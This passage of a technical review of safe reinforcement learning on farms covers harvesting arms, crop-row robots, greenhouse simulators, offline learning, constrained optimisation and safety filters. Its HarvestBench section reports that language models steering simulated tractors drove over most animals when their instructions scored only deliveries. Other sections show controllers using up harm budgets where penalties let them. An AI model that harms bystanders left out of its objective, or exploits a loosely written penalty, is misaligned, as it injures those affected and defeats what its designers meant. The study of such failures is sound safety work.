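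### Collisions in training and in the field

The loader policies had to avoid falling, whereas a harvesting arm or a field robot has to avoid collisions. The developer has to decide what counts as a collision in the simulator.

Bashir, Ghose and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning for Path-Safe Target Reaching in Robotic Harvesting*, trained an arm to harvest lettuce that grows in shallow water channels. The cutting tool has to reach the stem from the side, just above the channel. They therefore drew an imaginary horizontal plane at the height of the cut and measured how far the tool or any of three wrist joints dipped below it. If $z_i$ is the height of part $i$ and $z_{\text{cut}}$ that of the plane, the dip at step $t$ and the deepest dip so far are

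$$b_t = \max\big(0,\; z_{\text{cut}} - \min_i z_{i,t}\big), \qquad b_t^{\max} = \max_{\tau \le t} b_\tau.$$

The reward penalized both quantities, and the simulator ended the attempt if $b_t^{\max}$ exceeded a hard limit. Without $b_t^{\max}$, an arm could hit the channel halfway through its movement and still count as safe because it finished in the right place.

In simulation, the arm reached 198 of 200 targets, and in 184 cases (92%) it also kept its whole path within 2 millimetres of the plane. Bashir and colleagues then trained a version without the path-safety terms. It met both conditions on only 63.5% of targets, and its deepest dip was 54 millimetres, compared with 10 for the original. Another version lacked the terms that kept the arm in a corridor beside the plant. It reached all 200 targets and ended closer to them, but its path was safe on only 73%. A developer who measured only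 whether the arm reached its targets would have chosen this less safe version. Each version was trained only once, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

On the real arm, Bashir and colleagues turned off the random variation and smoothed the commands. Separate software outside the policy stopped the arm if its acceleration exceeded a limit. In a bench test, the policy brought the arm within 20 millimetres of 142 out of 150 targets, compared with 120 to 132 for three conventional motion planners. The planners were far more precise when they succeeded, with median errors below 2 millimetres, compared with 9.8 for the policy. The policy's movements were smoother, though the command filter and the acceleration limit may partly explain this. Success in the bench test depended only on distance, so the 94.7% success rate can't be compared with the 92% for safe paths in simulation.

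In the greenhouse test of 144 lettuces, the arm reached 136, cut 124, kept hold of 111 and delivered 108 to the basket, a success rate of 75% for the whole task. The "complete harvesting rate" of 86.1% in the abstract is the share of plants cut. Only eight of the 36 failures came before the arm reached the plant, so better reaching would recover at most eight lettuces. The other 28 came afterwards. Training had not included cutting or any contact with plants, so most of the losses occurred in a part of the job that the simulator left out.

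The crop-row robot in the study by Tommaselli, Affonso and colleagues (2026), in *LeCropFollow*, drives between rows of maize, under the leaves, where satellite positioning is unreliable. Its policy learns a model of how the camera view will change and uses it to compare possible movements before each step. Tommaselli and colleagues trained it among plain coloured cylinders 75 centimetres apart. Any collision ended the attempt at once, after a short grace period at the start. The reward for each step was

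$$r = \frac{e^{\,r_{\text{task}}}}{1 + e^{\,p_{\text{stability}} + p_{\text{collision}}}},$$

where $r_{\text{task}}$ is zero at the target speed and negative otherwise, and the penalties are zero when the robot drives steadily without touching anything. The best possible reward is therefore 0.5 a step. A collision sets $p_{\text{collision}}$ to 30, which reduces the reward practically to zero. The collision also ends the attempt, so the robot loses all later rewards, worth at most $0.5/(1-0.99) = 50$ points at the study's discount factor.

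After this training, the robot still collided 61 times in 12 runs along a 74.6-metre row, or about once every 15 metres, and a person had to put it back in the middle of the row each time. Two conventional navigation systems did no better, averaging 5.3 and 6.5 collisions a run against 5.1 for the learned policy, even though Tommaselli and colleagues had tuned both to the field. The learned policy was clearly better where plants were missing. It crossed an 8.7-metre gap in 14 of 15 runs, while the conventional camera system did so in one and the laser-based system in eight.

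Many of the remaining collisions began when rough ground or a fallen stalk knocked the robot off its heading, and the cylinder rows had no fallen stalks. The robot also could not stop when the view was unclear, because the software set a minimum speed of 0.1 metres a second. Five collisions a run are a nuisance for a compact robot that a person can put back in the row, but they would be unacceptable for a tractor.

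### Simulated greenhouses and competition records

A greenhouse is harder to model from experiments than a loader because the test commands affect a living crop. Researchers therefore usually start from a published physical model and adjust it to fit records of ordinary operation.

*GreenLight-Gym* (van Laatum, van Henten and Boersma, 2024) presents a fast version of such a model for a tomato greenhouse. The model tracks 28 quantities, has 208 parameters and uses ten weather variables. It runs more than 1,800 steps a second on one processor core, so simulating 60 days in the five-minute steps of the paper's speed test takes about ten seconds.

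The controller operates the heating, carbon dioxide supply, vents, lamps and two kinds of screen. Its reward is the value of the fruit growth minus the cost of resources and a penalty for leaving set ranges, such as 15 to 34 °C for temperature. The penalty grows with the distance outside the range, but a controller can still learn to leave the range if the extra profit exceeds the penalty.

To test robustness, van Laatum and colleagues varied 28 crop parameters by up to 30%. Two learning algorithms beat a rule-based controller at every level of variation, and their climate penalties hardly changed. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the simulator drew new parameter values at every step, so high and low values largely cancelled out. Over 60 days of five-minute steps, a parameter's average would typically differ from its normal value by only about 0.13%, whereas a real tomato variety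 that grows 20% more slowly does so all season. The loader's simulator kept its randomly drawn values fixed throughout each attempt.

The experiment also left out the parameters that matter most for frost or overheating, such as heat loss and vent size. Van Laatum and colleagues suggest that the penalties stayed steady because crop parameters have little effect on the climate. They used the same two months of weather for training and testing. They describe their results as an upper limit because the controllers had exact measurements and full knowledge of the weather.

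The study behind *Calibration-First Reward-Component Auditing for Reinforcement Learning Control in Smart Greenhouses* adjusted this simulator to real greenhouses. Its data came from the second Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge, a competition in which teams grew cherry tomatoes. The researchers replayed the recorded weather and control actions in the simulator and compared the resulting air with the measurements. They tried 24 sets of values for 12 parameters, including vent opening, leakage and boiler capacity, and scored each set by

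$$J = \frac{E_T}{5} + \frac{E_{RH}}{20} + \frac{E_{CO_2}}{500},$$

where the $E$ terms are the typical errors in temperature (°C), relative humidity (percentage points) and carbon dioxide (parts per million). A lower score is better. Besides the drop of 563 parts per million in the carbon dioxide error mentioned earlier, the best set reduced the average errors by 0.18 °C and 4.3 percentage points.

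These averages hide large differences between the four greenhouses. Positive numbers in the table are reductions in error:

| Greenhouse | Temperature (°C) | Relative humidity (points) | Carbon dioxide (ppm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AICU | −0.03 | 4.2 | 113 |
| Automatoes | −0.83 | 6.4 | 1,759 |
| Digilog | 0.65 | 2.2 | 63 |
| Reference | 0.84 | 4.3 | 91 |

Most of the improvement in carbon dioxide comes from one greenhouse. The published average counts that greenhouse twice because the researchers prepared its data in two ways that gave identical results. The other three greenhouses improved by an average of 89 parts per million. The temperature error grew in two of the four greenhouses. The study's rule allowed this error to grow by up to 1 °C, although the abstract says that no temperature result got worse.

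This happened because of the scoring formula. For Automatoes, the better carbon dioxide prediction raised the score by 3.5 points, while the worse temperature prediction lowered it by only 0.17. That trade-off may be acceptable for predicting growth, but it is a poor one for preventing frost. In the cold-night example, the greenhouse that started at 10 °C ended the bad step at 0.8 °C, so an additional error of 0.83 °C would exceed its margin above freezing.

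The check on each greenhouse was also short, using only three days of records. The researchers scored the candidates on the first half and validated them on the second. A day and a half of validation can't show how the simulator performs over a season or in a rare cold spell. The researchers also used the validation data to help decide which candidates were acceptable, so the test wasn't fully independent. Some of the chosen values lie at the edge of the permitted range, and the researchers caution against treating them as properties of real equipment.

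Calibrating the simulator nevertheless changed the conclusions about the controllers, which add bounded corrections to a rule-based controller. With the simulator's usual reward, the average return fell from 168.8 before calibration to 89.5 after it. Before calibration, the study's clearest behavioural finding was that the two groups of controllers differed in how predictably they used their screens. After calibration, simple rules explained about 94% of the variation in actions across all the equipment for both groups. A developer who relied on the uncalibrated simulator would have overestimated the return and credited the new reward with an effect that largely disappeared. The study didn't run any of its controllers in a real greenhouse.

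### Learning from records alone

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on a fixed set of records, without a simulator. Each record holds a state, the action someone took, the reward and the next state. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026) recommends the method where past data are plentiful and new trials are costly. It gives the operating logs of particle accelerators as an example, and years of greenhouse logs also fit.

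Many algorithms learn a value $Q(s,a)$, the return to expect after action $a$ in state $s$. They adjust it towards the target

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'),$$

which adds the reward just received to the discounted value of the best next action. The trouble comes from the maximum. For actions missing from the records, the value is a guess that the network extends from other data. Some guesses are too high, and the maximum picks them out. A controller that explores would try the overrated action, receive a poor reward and correct the value. With fixed records, the mistake stays and spreads to earlier states. If every maximum is too high by $b$, the error $e$ in the values satisfies $e = \gamma(e + b)$, so

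$$e = \frac{\gamma\, b}{1-\gamma}.$$

At the lettuce study's discount factor of 0.98, the error grows to 49 times $b$.

On a farm, the guesses can favour dangerous actions. On a dark night at −5 °C with its vents shut, the lettuce greenhouse needs 122 watts of heat per square metre to stay at 15 °C and about 92 to stay at 10 °C. If a careful grower's records contain only heating levels between these two, less heating saves money and does little harm within that range, so a network may learn that value rises as heating falls. If it extends this trend to zero heating, it will predict a saving four times as large as any in the records, but the greenhouse would reach freezing point in just under two hours.

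Conservative Q-learning counters this by lowering the value of actions that are missing from the data, as *DiSA-IQL* (2025), a study of soft robots, explains. In its standard form, the algorithm minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_D\big[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\big] + \alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_D\big[\log \textstyle\sum_{a} e^{Q(s,a)}\big] - \mathbb{E}_D\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big).$$

$\mathbb{E}_D$ is the average over the records, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The first term fits the values to their targets. The second pushes down high values in general and pushes up those of recorded actions. For a simple table of values, with the targets held fixed, setting the derivative to zero gives

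$$Q(s,a) = y(s,a) - \alpha\left(\frac{\mu(a \mid s)}{\beta(a \mid s)} - 1\right).$$

Here $\beta$ is the share of the records in which the grower chose the action, and $\mu$ is the share in which the algorithm would choose it if it picked actions in proportion to $e^{Q}$. When the two shares are equal, there is no penalty. If the algorithm would choose an action half the time but the grower chose it in only 1% of cases, the penalty is $49\alpha$. As the grower's share approaches zero, the penalty grows without limit. In a neural network, the penalty on one action also affects similar actions because they share weights.

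Implicit Q-learning instead never evaluates an unrecorded action. It estimates how good the better recorded actions were by giving more weight to outcomes above the estimate than to those below. If a state led equally often to returns of 0 and 10, an ordinary average would be 5, but giving nine times the weight to outcomes above the estimate raises it to 9. The policy then copies the recorded actions, with a preference for the better ones. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) explains that one setting controls how strongly the policy favours high-value actions over copying the records. Plain copying, known as behaviour cloning, is the natural baseline, but the same paper says it does poorly when the records are few or the recorded decisions were mediocre.

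All these methods have a setting that trades improvement against caution, and the developer has to choose its value. Trying several policies on the farm to choose it would bring back the exploration that training on records was meant to avoid.

Conservative methods also don't learn that a missing action is dangerous. They only treat it as unattractive because it is missing. The probability of a set of records is, apart from the starting state,

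$$P(D) = \prod_t \beta(a_t \mid s_t)\, P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t),$$

and only the actions someone took appear in the product. Imagine two models of a greenhouse that agree about every recorded action. In one of them, opening the vents on a freezing night kills the crop, and in the other it does no harm. Both give the records the same probability, so the data can't show which is right. Ten more years of equally careful growing wouldn't help. A log from a night when the boiler failed would, because it shows what cold air does to that greenhouse and that crop.

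A policy that stays close to the records is therefore about as safe as the growers were, but only in the conditions they faced. Small mistakes can lead it away from those conditions. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* notes that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the number of steps. Suppose the policy makes a mistake in 1% of familiar half-hours. If it recovers immediately, a 48-step day has about half a bad step on average. If each mistake leads to an unfamiliar state from which it never recovers, the average is about ten bad steps.

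Some recent farm projects use records to build or adjust a simulator rather than to train the policy directly. *NDRL* (2025), a study of irrigation and nitrogen for cotton, calibrated a crop simulator with field data from a farm in Xinjiang, in north-western China. It then trained two learning controllers in the simulator, rewarding yield and penalising crop stress. The greenhouse controller in *Hybrid Modeling, Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning, and Large Language Model Driven Control* (2025) can train online, by sending its actions to the real equipment, or "offline", which in that study means practising on a predictive model of the greenhouse.

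A simulator fitted to careful growers' records has the same gap in its data, but its physical equations can partly fill it. They can be used to calculate the heat lost through a vent opened in a frost, even if no grower ever opened one in those conditions. The resulting temperature estimate may be off by several degrees, but it will at least show the air getting colder. A purely learned model lacks these equations and could wrongly predict that opening the vent would leave the greenhouse warm and reduce the heating bill.

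## Learning under a limit on total harm

Even with an accurate simulator, a controller may freeze the crop if that raises its reward. A farmer can discourage this by subtracting a penalty for harm from the reward, or can leave the reward unchanged and have the controller maximize it within a separate limit on harm.

### The constrained Markov decision process

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) extends the ordinary kind with costs $c_1, \dots, c_m$, which measure harm at each step, and a limit $d_i$ on the expected total of each cost:

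$$\max_\pi \; J_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{c_i}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_i(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d_i .$$

Rewards and costs no longer have to be in the same unit. The reward can be in euros while the costs are in degree-hours of cold or kilograms of nitrate.

For their lettuce greenhouse, Liu, Fan and colleagues use a single cost that adds up every departure from the permitted climate. In each half-hour it is

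$$c = 0.003\,\ell + 0.005\,h + 0.0007\,m + 0.00005\,g,$$

where $\ell$ is the number of degrees below 10 °C, $h$ the degrees above 20 °C, $m$ the percentage points of relative humidity above 80%, and $g$ the parts per million of carbon dioxide outside the range from 500 to 1,600. The limit, or violation budget, is 0.7 for the whole 40-day crop. If cold were the only problem, that would cover about 117 degree-hours below 10 °C.

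The weights also make one degree of cold count as much as 4.3 points of excess humidity or 60 parts per million of carbon dioxide. Because one limit covers all four harms combined, a controller that reduces excess humidity can allow more cold without exceeding the limit.

### Totals, moments, averages and worst cases

Liu, Choi and Liu distinguish cumulative limits, such as a cap on the season's fertiliser, from instantaneous ones, such as a minimum temperature. An instantaneous limit has to hold at every step:

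$$c_j(s_t,a_t) \le \epsilon_j \quad \text{for every } t.$$

The choice matters because the same total can cause very different amounts of damage. A lettuce crop could use up 117 degree-hours in five days at 9 °C, which would do it little harm, or in ten hours at −2 °C, which could kill it. For instantaneous limits, Liu, Choi and Liu suggest changing each action to a permitted one before the machine carries it out.

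The CMDP formula also limits an average over all possible seasons. Suppose the budget is 100 degree-hours of cold. A controller incurs 50 in 19 crops out of 20 and 1,000 in the other, which is equivalent to three and a half days at −2 °C. Its average is 97.5, so it meets the limit even though it kills one crop in 20.

A limit on probability would rule this controller out. If $C$ is the season's total cost, the condition is

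$$P(C > d) \le \delta.$$

With $\delta$ at 1%, a controller that breaches the budget in 5% of crops fails the condition. The size of a breach makes no difference, so 101 degree-hours count the same as 1,000. Conditional value at risk does depend on size, because it averages the degree-hours over the worst share of crops. In the example, half of the worst 10% of crops incur 1,000 degree-hours and half incur 50, so the average is 525.

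It takes more evidence to show that a controller meets a stricter limit. To show with 95% confidence that a controller breaches its budget in fewer than 1% of crops, a grower would need 299 crops in a row without a breach. That would take almost 33 years in one lettuce greenhouse, so in practice the evidence can only come from a simulator.

A limit on expected total cost can also limit the probability of a freeze. If the cost is 1 the first time the air falls below freezing and 0 at every other step, the expected total equals the probability of a freeze. A budget of 0.01 then caps that probability at 1%, provided that the designer doesn't discount the cost.

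### Fixed penalties in nitrogen management

Much of the research on fertiliser sets no separate limit. Wu, Tao and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Nitrogen Management with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Crop Simulations*, trained controllers to fertilise simulated maize in Iowa and Florida. The daily reward was

$$r_t = 0.1\,Y_t - 0.1\,a_t - 0.1\,N_t - P_t.$$

$Y_t$ is the weight of the plants at harvest (zero on all other days), $a_t$ the nitrogen applied, and $N_t$ the nitrate that rain washes below the roots, all in kilograms per hectare. $P_t$ is a penalty for going over a season's threshold.

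These weights treat a kilogram of nitrate lost from the root zone as equal to a kilogram of maize plants. In the Florida simulation, a single dose of 160 kilograms per hectare lost 97 kilograms to leaching, which took only 9.7 points off a return of about 500. The trained controller applied 80 kilograms and lost 33. Its return was 126 points higher, but the reduced leaching accounted for only 6.4 of them. The controller learned to limit leaching mainly because nitrogen that stays in the soil feeds the crop.

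Such a weight can change greatly within a few months. In *Optimizing Crop Management with Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Tao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), a team with some of the same members trained controllers for both nitrogen and irrigation with five sets of weights. Four sets gave leaching a weight of zero. The fifth gave leaching a weight of 5 and yield a weight of 0.2, so a kilogram of leached nitrate now cancelled out 25 kilograms of yield.

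A farmer cannot tell from either study's weights how much nitrate will reach the groundwater. If the law limited leaching to 50 kilograms per hectare, the developer would have to guess a weight, train a controller, measure its leaching in the simulator and try again. The right weight would also depend on soil, rain and prices. If the price of maize doubled and the developer raised the weight on yield to match, the old penalty on leaching would be only half as large relative to the reward for yield.

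A limit on total harm can select a policy that no penalty weight would. For example, three policies might have profits of 100, 80 and 60 and leaching of 10, 6 and 0. Under a leaching limit of 7, the policy with a profit of 80 is the best one allowed. If the score is instead profit minus $w$ times leaching, the three policies score $100-10w$, $80-6w$ and 60. The most profitable policy scores highest when $w$ is below 4, and the policy without leaching scores highest when $w$ is above 4, so no value of $w$ selects the policy with a profit of 80.

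Hand-written penalties are also easy to get wrong. The formula printed by Wu and colleagues sets $P_t$ to the season's nitrogen so far minus the threshold, on any day when the controller fertilises. This is negative below the threshold, so the penalty would become a bonus for fertilising. The returns they report are consistent with a penalty of zero below the threshold, so their program presumably counts only the nitrogen above it.

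Fixed penalties remain in use. *NDRL*, the cotton study, sets the reward of its higher-level controller to −5,370 once the season's irrigation reaches 537 millimetres or its nitrogen reaches 250 kilograms per hectare, the totals that the researchers gave their control plots. The penalty is about as large as a season's yield in kilograms per hectare, so it is a strong deterrent. But it is the same for an excess of one kilogram as for an excess of 100, and the controller learns about it only by incurring it.

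### The Lagrangian method

The Lagrangian method adjusts the penalty weight automatically until harm matches the budget. It combines return and cost in one expression,

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big),$$

where the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$ is the penalty weight. Training repeats three steps:

1. The controller runs its current policy for a few crops, and the program records rewards and costs.
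2. The learning algorithm improves the policy as usual, but with the penalised reward $\tilde r_t = r_t - \lambda c_t$.
3. The program compares the cost with the budget and updates the multiplier, where $\alpha$ is a learning rate:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \alpha\,(J_c(\pi) - d)\big).$$

Liu, Fan and colleagues update the multiplier after every four simulated crops. It starts at 1.0, with a learning rate of 0.01 and a budget of 0.7. If the measured cost is 0.858, which is what their controller with a fixed penalty incurred, the update gives

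$$\lambda = 1.0 + 0.01 \times (0.858 - 0.7) = 1.00158.$$

At that rate the multiplier would take 633 updates to reach 2, but the whole training run has only about 520. Larger breaches of the budget raise it faster. For example, a cost of 7, ten times the budget, would add 0.063 per update.

With the multiplier at 1, the controller incurs a penalty of 0.3 cents per square metre for each half hour the greenhouse is one degree below 10 °C. Keeping a closed greenhouse one degree warmer for that time costs about 0.04 cents per square metre, so heating is much cheaper. But the multiplier falls if total harm stays below the budget. Below about 0.13, the penalty for letting the greenhouse cool is less than the cost of heating it, and the study allows values down to 0.05. A controller trained this way therefore tends to use up its harm budget when allowing harm saves money.

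The method can also meet the limit on average by exceeding it in some seasons and staying under it in others. In the example with three policies, a multiplier of 4 gives the most and least profitable policies the same score. Using the most profitable policy in 70% of seasons and the least profitable in 30% produces an average leaching of exactly 7 and an average profit of 88. That is more profit than the 80-profit policy earns, but leaching exceeds the limit in the 70% of seasons that use the most profitable policy.

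Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) note in *Exchange Policy Optimization Algorithm for Semi-Infinite Safe Reinforcement Learning* that Lagrangian methods often oscillate severely during training. The multiplier keeps rising while the cost exceeds the budget, so it peaks just as the cost comes back within budget. The strong penalty then pushes the cost well below the budget, the multiplier falls, and violations return. One remedy adds terms for the size of the current violation and how fast it is changing, so that the penalty can ease sooner.

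Constrained policy optimisation, a method from 2017, puts the limit into each policy update instead. In its usual form it looks for the change $\Delta$ in the network's weights that solves

$$\max_\Delta \; g^\top \Delta \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi_k) + b^\top \Delta \le d, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^\top H \Delta \le \delta.$$

Here $g$ and $b$ are the slopes of the return and the cost, and $H$ measures how strongly a change in the weights alters the policy. The last condition keeps the new policy inside a trust region, the region around the old policy where straight-line approximations are fairly accurate. If the old policy meets the limit, the new one should roughly meet it too, which makes the method better suited to learning on a real machine. But Zhang and colleagues point out that the approximations introduce errors and that methods of this type mostly suit problems with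 one constraint. The program must also estimate both slopes from experience, which is scarce on a farm.

### What the limit achieved in the lettuce greenhouse

Liu, Fan and colleagues compared a PPO controller with a fixed penalty to four versions that used the Lagrangian method. Some of these versions also included two changes unrelated to safety. One replaced the ordinary neural network, which applies the same fixed function at each unit, with a Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN), which learns a separate curve for every connection. The other added the time of day to the observations.

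| Controller | Profit (€ per m²) | Violation cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | 3.782 ± 0.146 | 0.858 ± 0.027 |
| Limit only | 3.543 ± 0.061 | 0.695 ± 0.026 |
| Limit and KAN | 3.635 ± 0.064 | 0.712 ± 0.039 |
| Limit and time of day | 3.755 ± 0.165 | 0.710 ± 0.025 |
| Limit, KAN and time of day | 3.892 ± 0.147 | 0.698 ± 0.029 |

According to the abstract, the full version reduced violations by 18.65% and raised profit by 2.91%. The fall in violations is more than five times the spread of either controller, so it is convincing within the simulator. The rise in profit is €0.11, which is less than the spread of either controller and could easily be due to chance. Liu, Fan and colleagues don't say how many runs the spreads cover, so a reader can't calculate how reliable the averages are.

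The limit reduced profit by 6.32% when the controllers being compared had the same network and observations. This is the best estimate of the limit's cost, because the comparison in the abstract changes the network and the observations as well. Liu, Fan and colleagues also trained controllers with the better network and the time of day but without the limit, and these earned higher returns in training than the ordinary PPO controller. They don't report the violations or profits of these controllers, which might have earned more than €3.892.

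The study also tested only one fixed penalty. A larger one might have brought violations down to 0.7 as well, so the results don't show that an adaptive multiplier works better than a well-chosen fixed penalty. The multiplier's practical advantage is that the developer can set the budget directly instead of searching for a penalty that meets it.

The budget holds only approximately. Two versions exceed it on average. The full version averages 0.698, and if its results follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.029, nearly half of its runs exceed the 0.7 budget.

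The improvement is also uneven because all the harms share one multiplier. The full version reduced humidity violations by 20.3% and carbon dioxide violations by 15.6%, but temperature violations by only 9.2%, even though cold, unlike humidity or carbon dioxide, can kill the crop in a night.

All of this was simulated, with perfect six-hour forecasts and a single weather record. The simulator varied its 28 parameters by up to 2.5% but redrew them at every step, which was also a weakness of the tomato simulator. In a real greenhouse, forecast errors would probably cause more violations. If the grower used the finished policy without further training, the multiplier would stay fixed and couldn't correct for them.

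### How discounting shortens a 40-day budget

The CMDP formula multiplies the cost at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$. With the lettuce study's discount factor of 0.98 per half-hour, the weights of all the steps add up to

$$1 + 0.98 + 0.98^2 + \cdots = \frac{1}{1-0.98} = 50.$$

A budget meant for 1,920 steps therefore covers the equivalent of 50 steps, or about 25 hours. The first three days account for 94.5% of the total weight. A violation at the start of day 11 counts 0.006% as much as one at the start of the crop.

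Taken literally, the formula would permit a ruined crop. A greenhouse that stayed at 5.3 °C, almost five degrees below the minimum, for all 40 days would incur a constant cost of 0.014 per step. With discounting, the total would be $50 \times 0.014 = 0.7$, which equals the budget. Without discounting, it would be 26.9, or 38 times the budget.

The study's program probably didn't work this way. All four controllers with the limit ended within 2% of 0.7, and the profits in the same table are plain 40-day totals. The violation costs are therefore probably plain totals too, and the program probably used them to update the multiplier. If so, the published formula doesn't describe the limit that the controllers learned to meet.

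Discounting still affects the policy update. PPO usually judges each action by the discounted rewards and penalties that follow it. A mistake on night 30 then counts as much as one on night 1, but the consequences of each action fade with the 17-hour half-life mentioned earlier. That works for temperature because the penalty for opening a vent on a cold night arrives within the hour. It would work badly for disease, because if a damp night led to mould five days later, the penalty would carry only 0.8% of its full weight when the controller learned how to ventilate that night.

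A designer can discount harm and reward at different rates. In their test of an aircraft that sprays a field, Zhang and colleagues use a discount factor of 0.95 for the reward and 1 for the doses, so spray applied at the end of the flight counts in full.

### A dose limit at every point of a field

A single limit on total spray can't ensure that each part of a field gets the right dose. In Zhang and colleagues' simulated task, an aircraft flies over a field 20 units long and 2 wide, with crops planted around three centres. At each step, the aircraft chooses a direction, moves a fixed distance and sprays. Its reward increases as it approaches the far edge, where it earns a bonus of 10.

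From position $s$, the aircraft delivers a dose of $1/(1+\lVert y-s \rVert^2)$ to a point $y$, so nearby plants receive the most. Over the flight, every point has to receive at least its own minimum:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \frac{1}{1+\lVert y-s_t \rVert^2}\Big] \;\ge\; 2.8 \sum_{i=1}^{3} e^{-2\lVert y-P_i \rVert^2} \quad \text{for every } y.$$

$P_1$, $P_2$ and $P_3$ are the planting centres. The minimum is 2.8 at a centre and about 0.4 one unit away from it.

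A field contains infinitely many points, so the controller faces infinitely many limits. An obvious shortcut is to check a fixed grid. Zhang and colleagues instead keep a short list of troublesome points and revise it as the policy changes:

1. They search the field, first on a coarse grid and then on finer ones, for a point whose dose falls short by more than 0.1.
2. They add that point to the list.
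3. They train the policy for five rounds with the Lagrangian method, using a separate multiplier for each listed point.
4. They remove any point whose multiplier has fallen to zero, because its limit no longer affects the policy.

The process, called the exchange algorithm, stops when the search finds no shortfall above 0.1. In tests with 20 random seeds, the largest shortfall fell quickly to zero, and the list rarely needed more than about five points.

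They compared it with CRPO, which alternates between raising the reward and reducing violations, on fixed grids of 100, 2,500 and 10,000 points. Finer grids reduced the shortfalls, but even the finest didn't eliminate them. SI-CPPO, a method designed for infinitely many limits, learned more slowly, oscillated and left significant shortfalls.

Zhang and colleagues blame the grid's failure on the unchecked points between its nodes, but this is doubtful for the finest grid. Its nodes are at most about 0.2 units apart, and the minimum dose varies smoothly. By a rough calculation, a policy that met all 10,000 limits could fall short by only about 0.06 between nodes, which is less than the 0.1 the exchange algorithm tolerates. Any larger shortfall would have to come from CRPO's difficulty in meeting so many limits at once. The experiment therefore supports the short list as a way to make training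 manageable, but it is weaker evidence that fine grids miss dangerous spots.

The exchange algorithm comes with a proof that no point will fall short of the minimum by more than the tolerance. The proof assumes that the program solves the problem for each list exactly, which five rounds of neural-network training can't guarantee. The same tolerance is also a larger share of the minimum where the minimum is lower. A shortfall of 0.1 is 4% of the minimum at a planting centre but 26% one unit away.

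More seriously for a farm, every limit in this task is a minimum, so an aircraft that circled over one centre several times could meet them all while giving the plants far too high a dose. A designer could add a maximum dose for each point and search for excesses in the same way as for shortfalls.

### Harms that nobody lists

A limit on total harm doesn't cover harms that the designer leaves out of the cost function. *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example, using language models that make decisions for simulated tractors. It shows what happens to animals when the stated goal omits them, though it involves no exploration because the models don't learn during the test.

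Two tractors collect maize while animals wander across their route. When something blocks the way, the autopilot stops and a fresh copy of the model chooses whether to drive on, swerve (which usually uses 2 units of fuel), or leave the pasture, which uses more. Driving over a rock uses 10 units and dents the tractor, but driving over an animal or a hay bale carries no penalty.

When the instructions listed only crdeliveries of crops and teamwork as scored items, the eight models with comparable results drove over between 85% and 100% of the animals they met. They almost never hit rocks, so they could steer around obstacles. Two models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, also played a version whose instructions listed the treatment of animals as a scored item, and each drove over fewer than 1% of the animals.

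A general appeal to morality was less dependable. When the instructions included a score for moral conduct but didn't define it, five of the six models that reason before answering drove over fewer than 6% of the animals, while two models that don't reason first drove over 89% and 99%. The effect also depended on unrelated text. Gemini 2.5 Flash drove over about 4% of the animals with a shorter set of instructions, but 39% with four extra lines on how the tractor moves.

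A reinforcement learning controller would probably do worse than the language models. Language models were trained on a great deal of text about animals, and some applied that knowledge when the instructions mentioned morality. A controller trained from scratch has only its reward and cost functions. If these penalize the fuel used in swerving but not hitting an animal, the policy with the highest return hits every animal in its way.

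Counting injuries to animals as harm would help only if the machine could detect the animals. If a mower's camera can't distinguish a fawn in long grass, the mower records no harm when it hits the fawn, so its controller learns nothing from the collision.

### Single disasters and breaches during training

Even a well-chosen list of costs can leave room for a disaster. On the cold night described earlier, two half-hours with the vents open and the heating off took the lettuce greenhouse to −2 °C. Suppose the controller then shuts the vents and heats at full power. At the ends of the four half-hours from the first mistake, the air is 7.2, 12.0, 5.4 and 0.8 degrees below the minimum. The total cost of the cold is

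$$0.003 \times (7.2 + 12.0 + 5.4 + 0.8) \approx 0.076,$$

or 11% of the budget. The controller could do this on nine nights and still meet the limit. Yet if it held the humidity at 81%, one point too high, for the whole 40 days, the cost would be 1.34 and it would use almost twice its budget. The cost grows in proportion to the size of a violation, whereas damage to a plant rises steeply near freezing.

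A designer can reduce this risk by giving frost its own budget or by making the cost climb faster as the temperature drops. Another option is to add the remaining budget to the controller's observations. If $z_t$ is what remains at step $t$, then

$$z_{t+1} = z_t - c_t,$$

and the program penalises the controller heavily once $z_t$ falls below zero. Zhang and colleagues list a method of this kind, Sauté RL. It applies the budget to each season separately, so a string of good seasons can't make up for a disastrous one. A single frost that costs less than the remaining budget would still get through.

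None of this prevents harm while the controller is learning. The Lagrangian method raises the penalty only after measuring a breach, and it aims to meet the limit only by the end of training. In the Iowa simulations of Wu and colleagues, the learner over-fertilised throughout its first 200 seasons. It began by picking each day's dose at random from 0, 40, 80, 120 and 160 kilograms per hectare. Over a 160-day season, random doses would total about 12,800 kilograms per hectare, 53 times what the trained policy used. In season 200, a fifth of its actions were still random, enough to apply about 2,560 kilograms per hectare.

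On a real farm, the penalty would also adapt very slowly. If a single greenhouse updated the multiplier after every four lettuce crops, the updates would be 160 days apart. At the rate in the worked example, the multiplier would take almost 28 years to rise by 10%. A higher learning rate would speed this up but make the oscillations worse, and the grower would lose several crops in each swing.

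## Checking each action before the machine carries it out

A safety filter is software between the policy and the machine that checks each proposed action and changes any that would break a limit. Unlike the Lagrangian method, it acts before the controller has done any harm. If the filter's predictions are correct, the machine stays within the limits even when the policy is untrained, so a filter can provide the stronger guarantee of safety during learning.

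### The filter loop

Each control step runs as follows:

1. The policy proposes an action.
2. The filter predicts what would happen if the machine carried it out.
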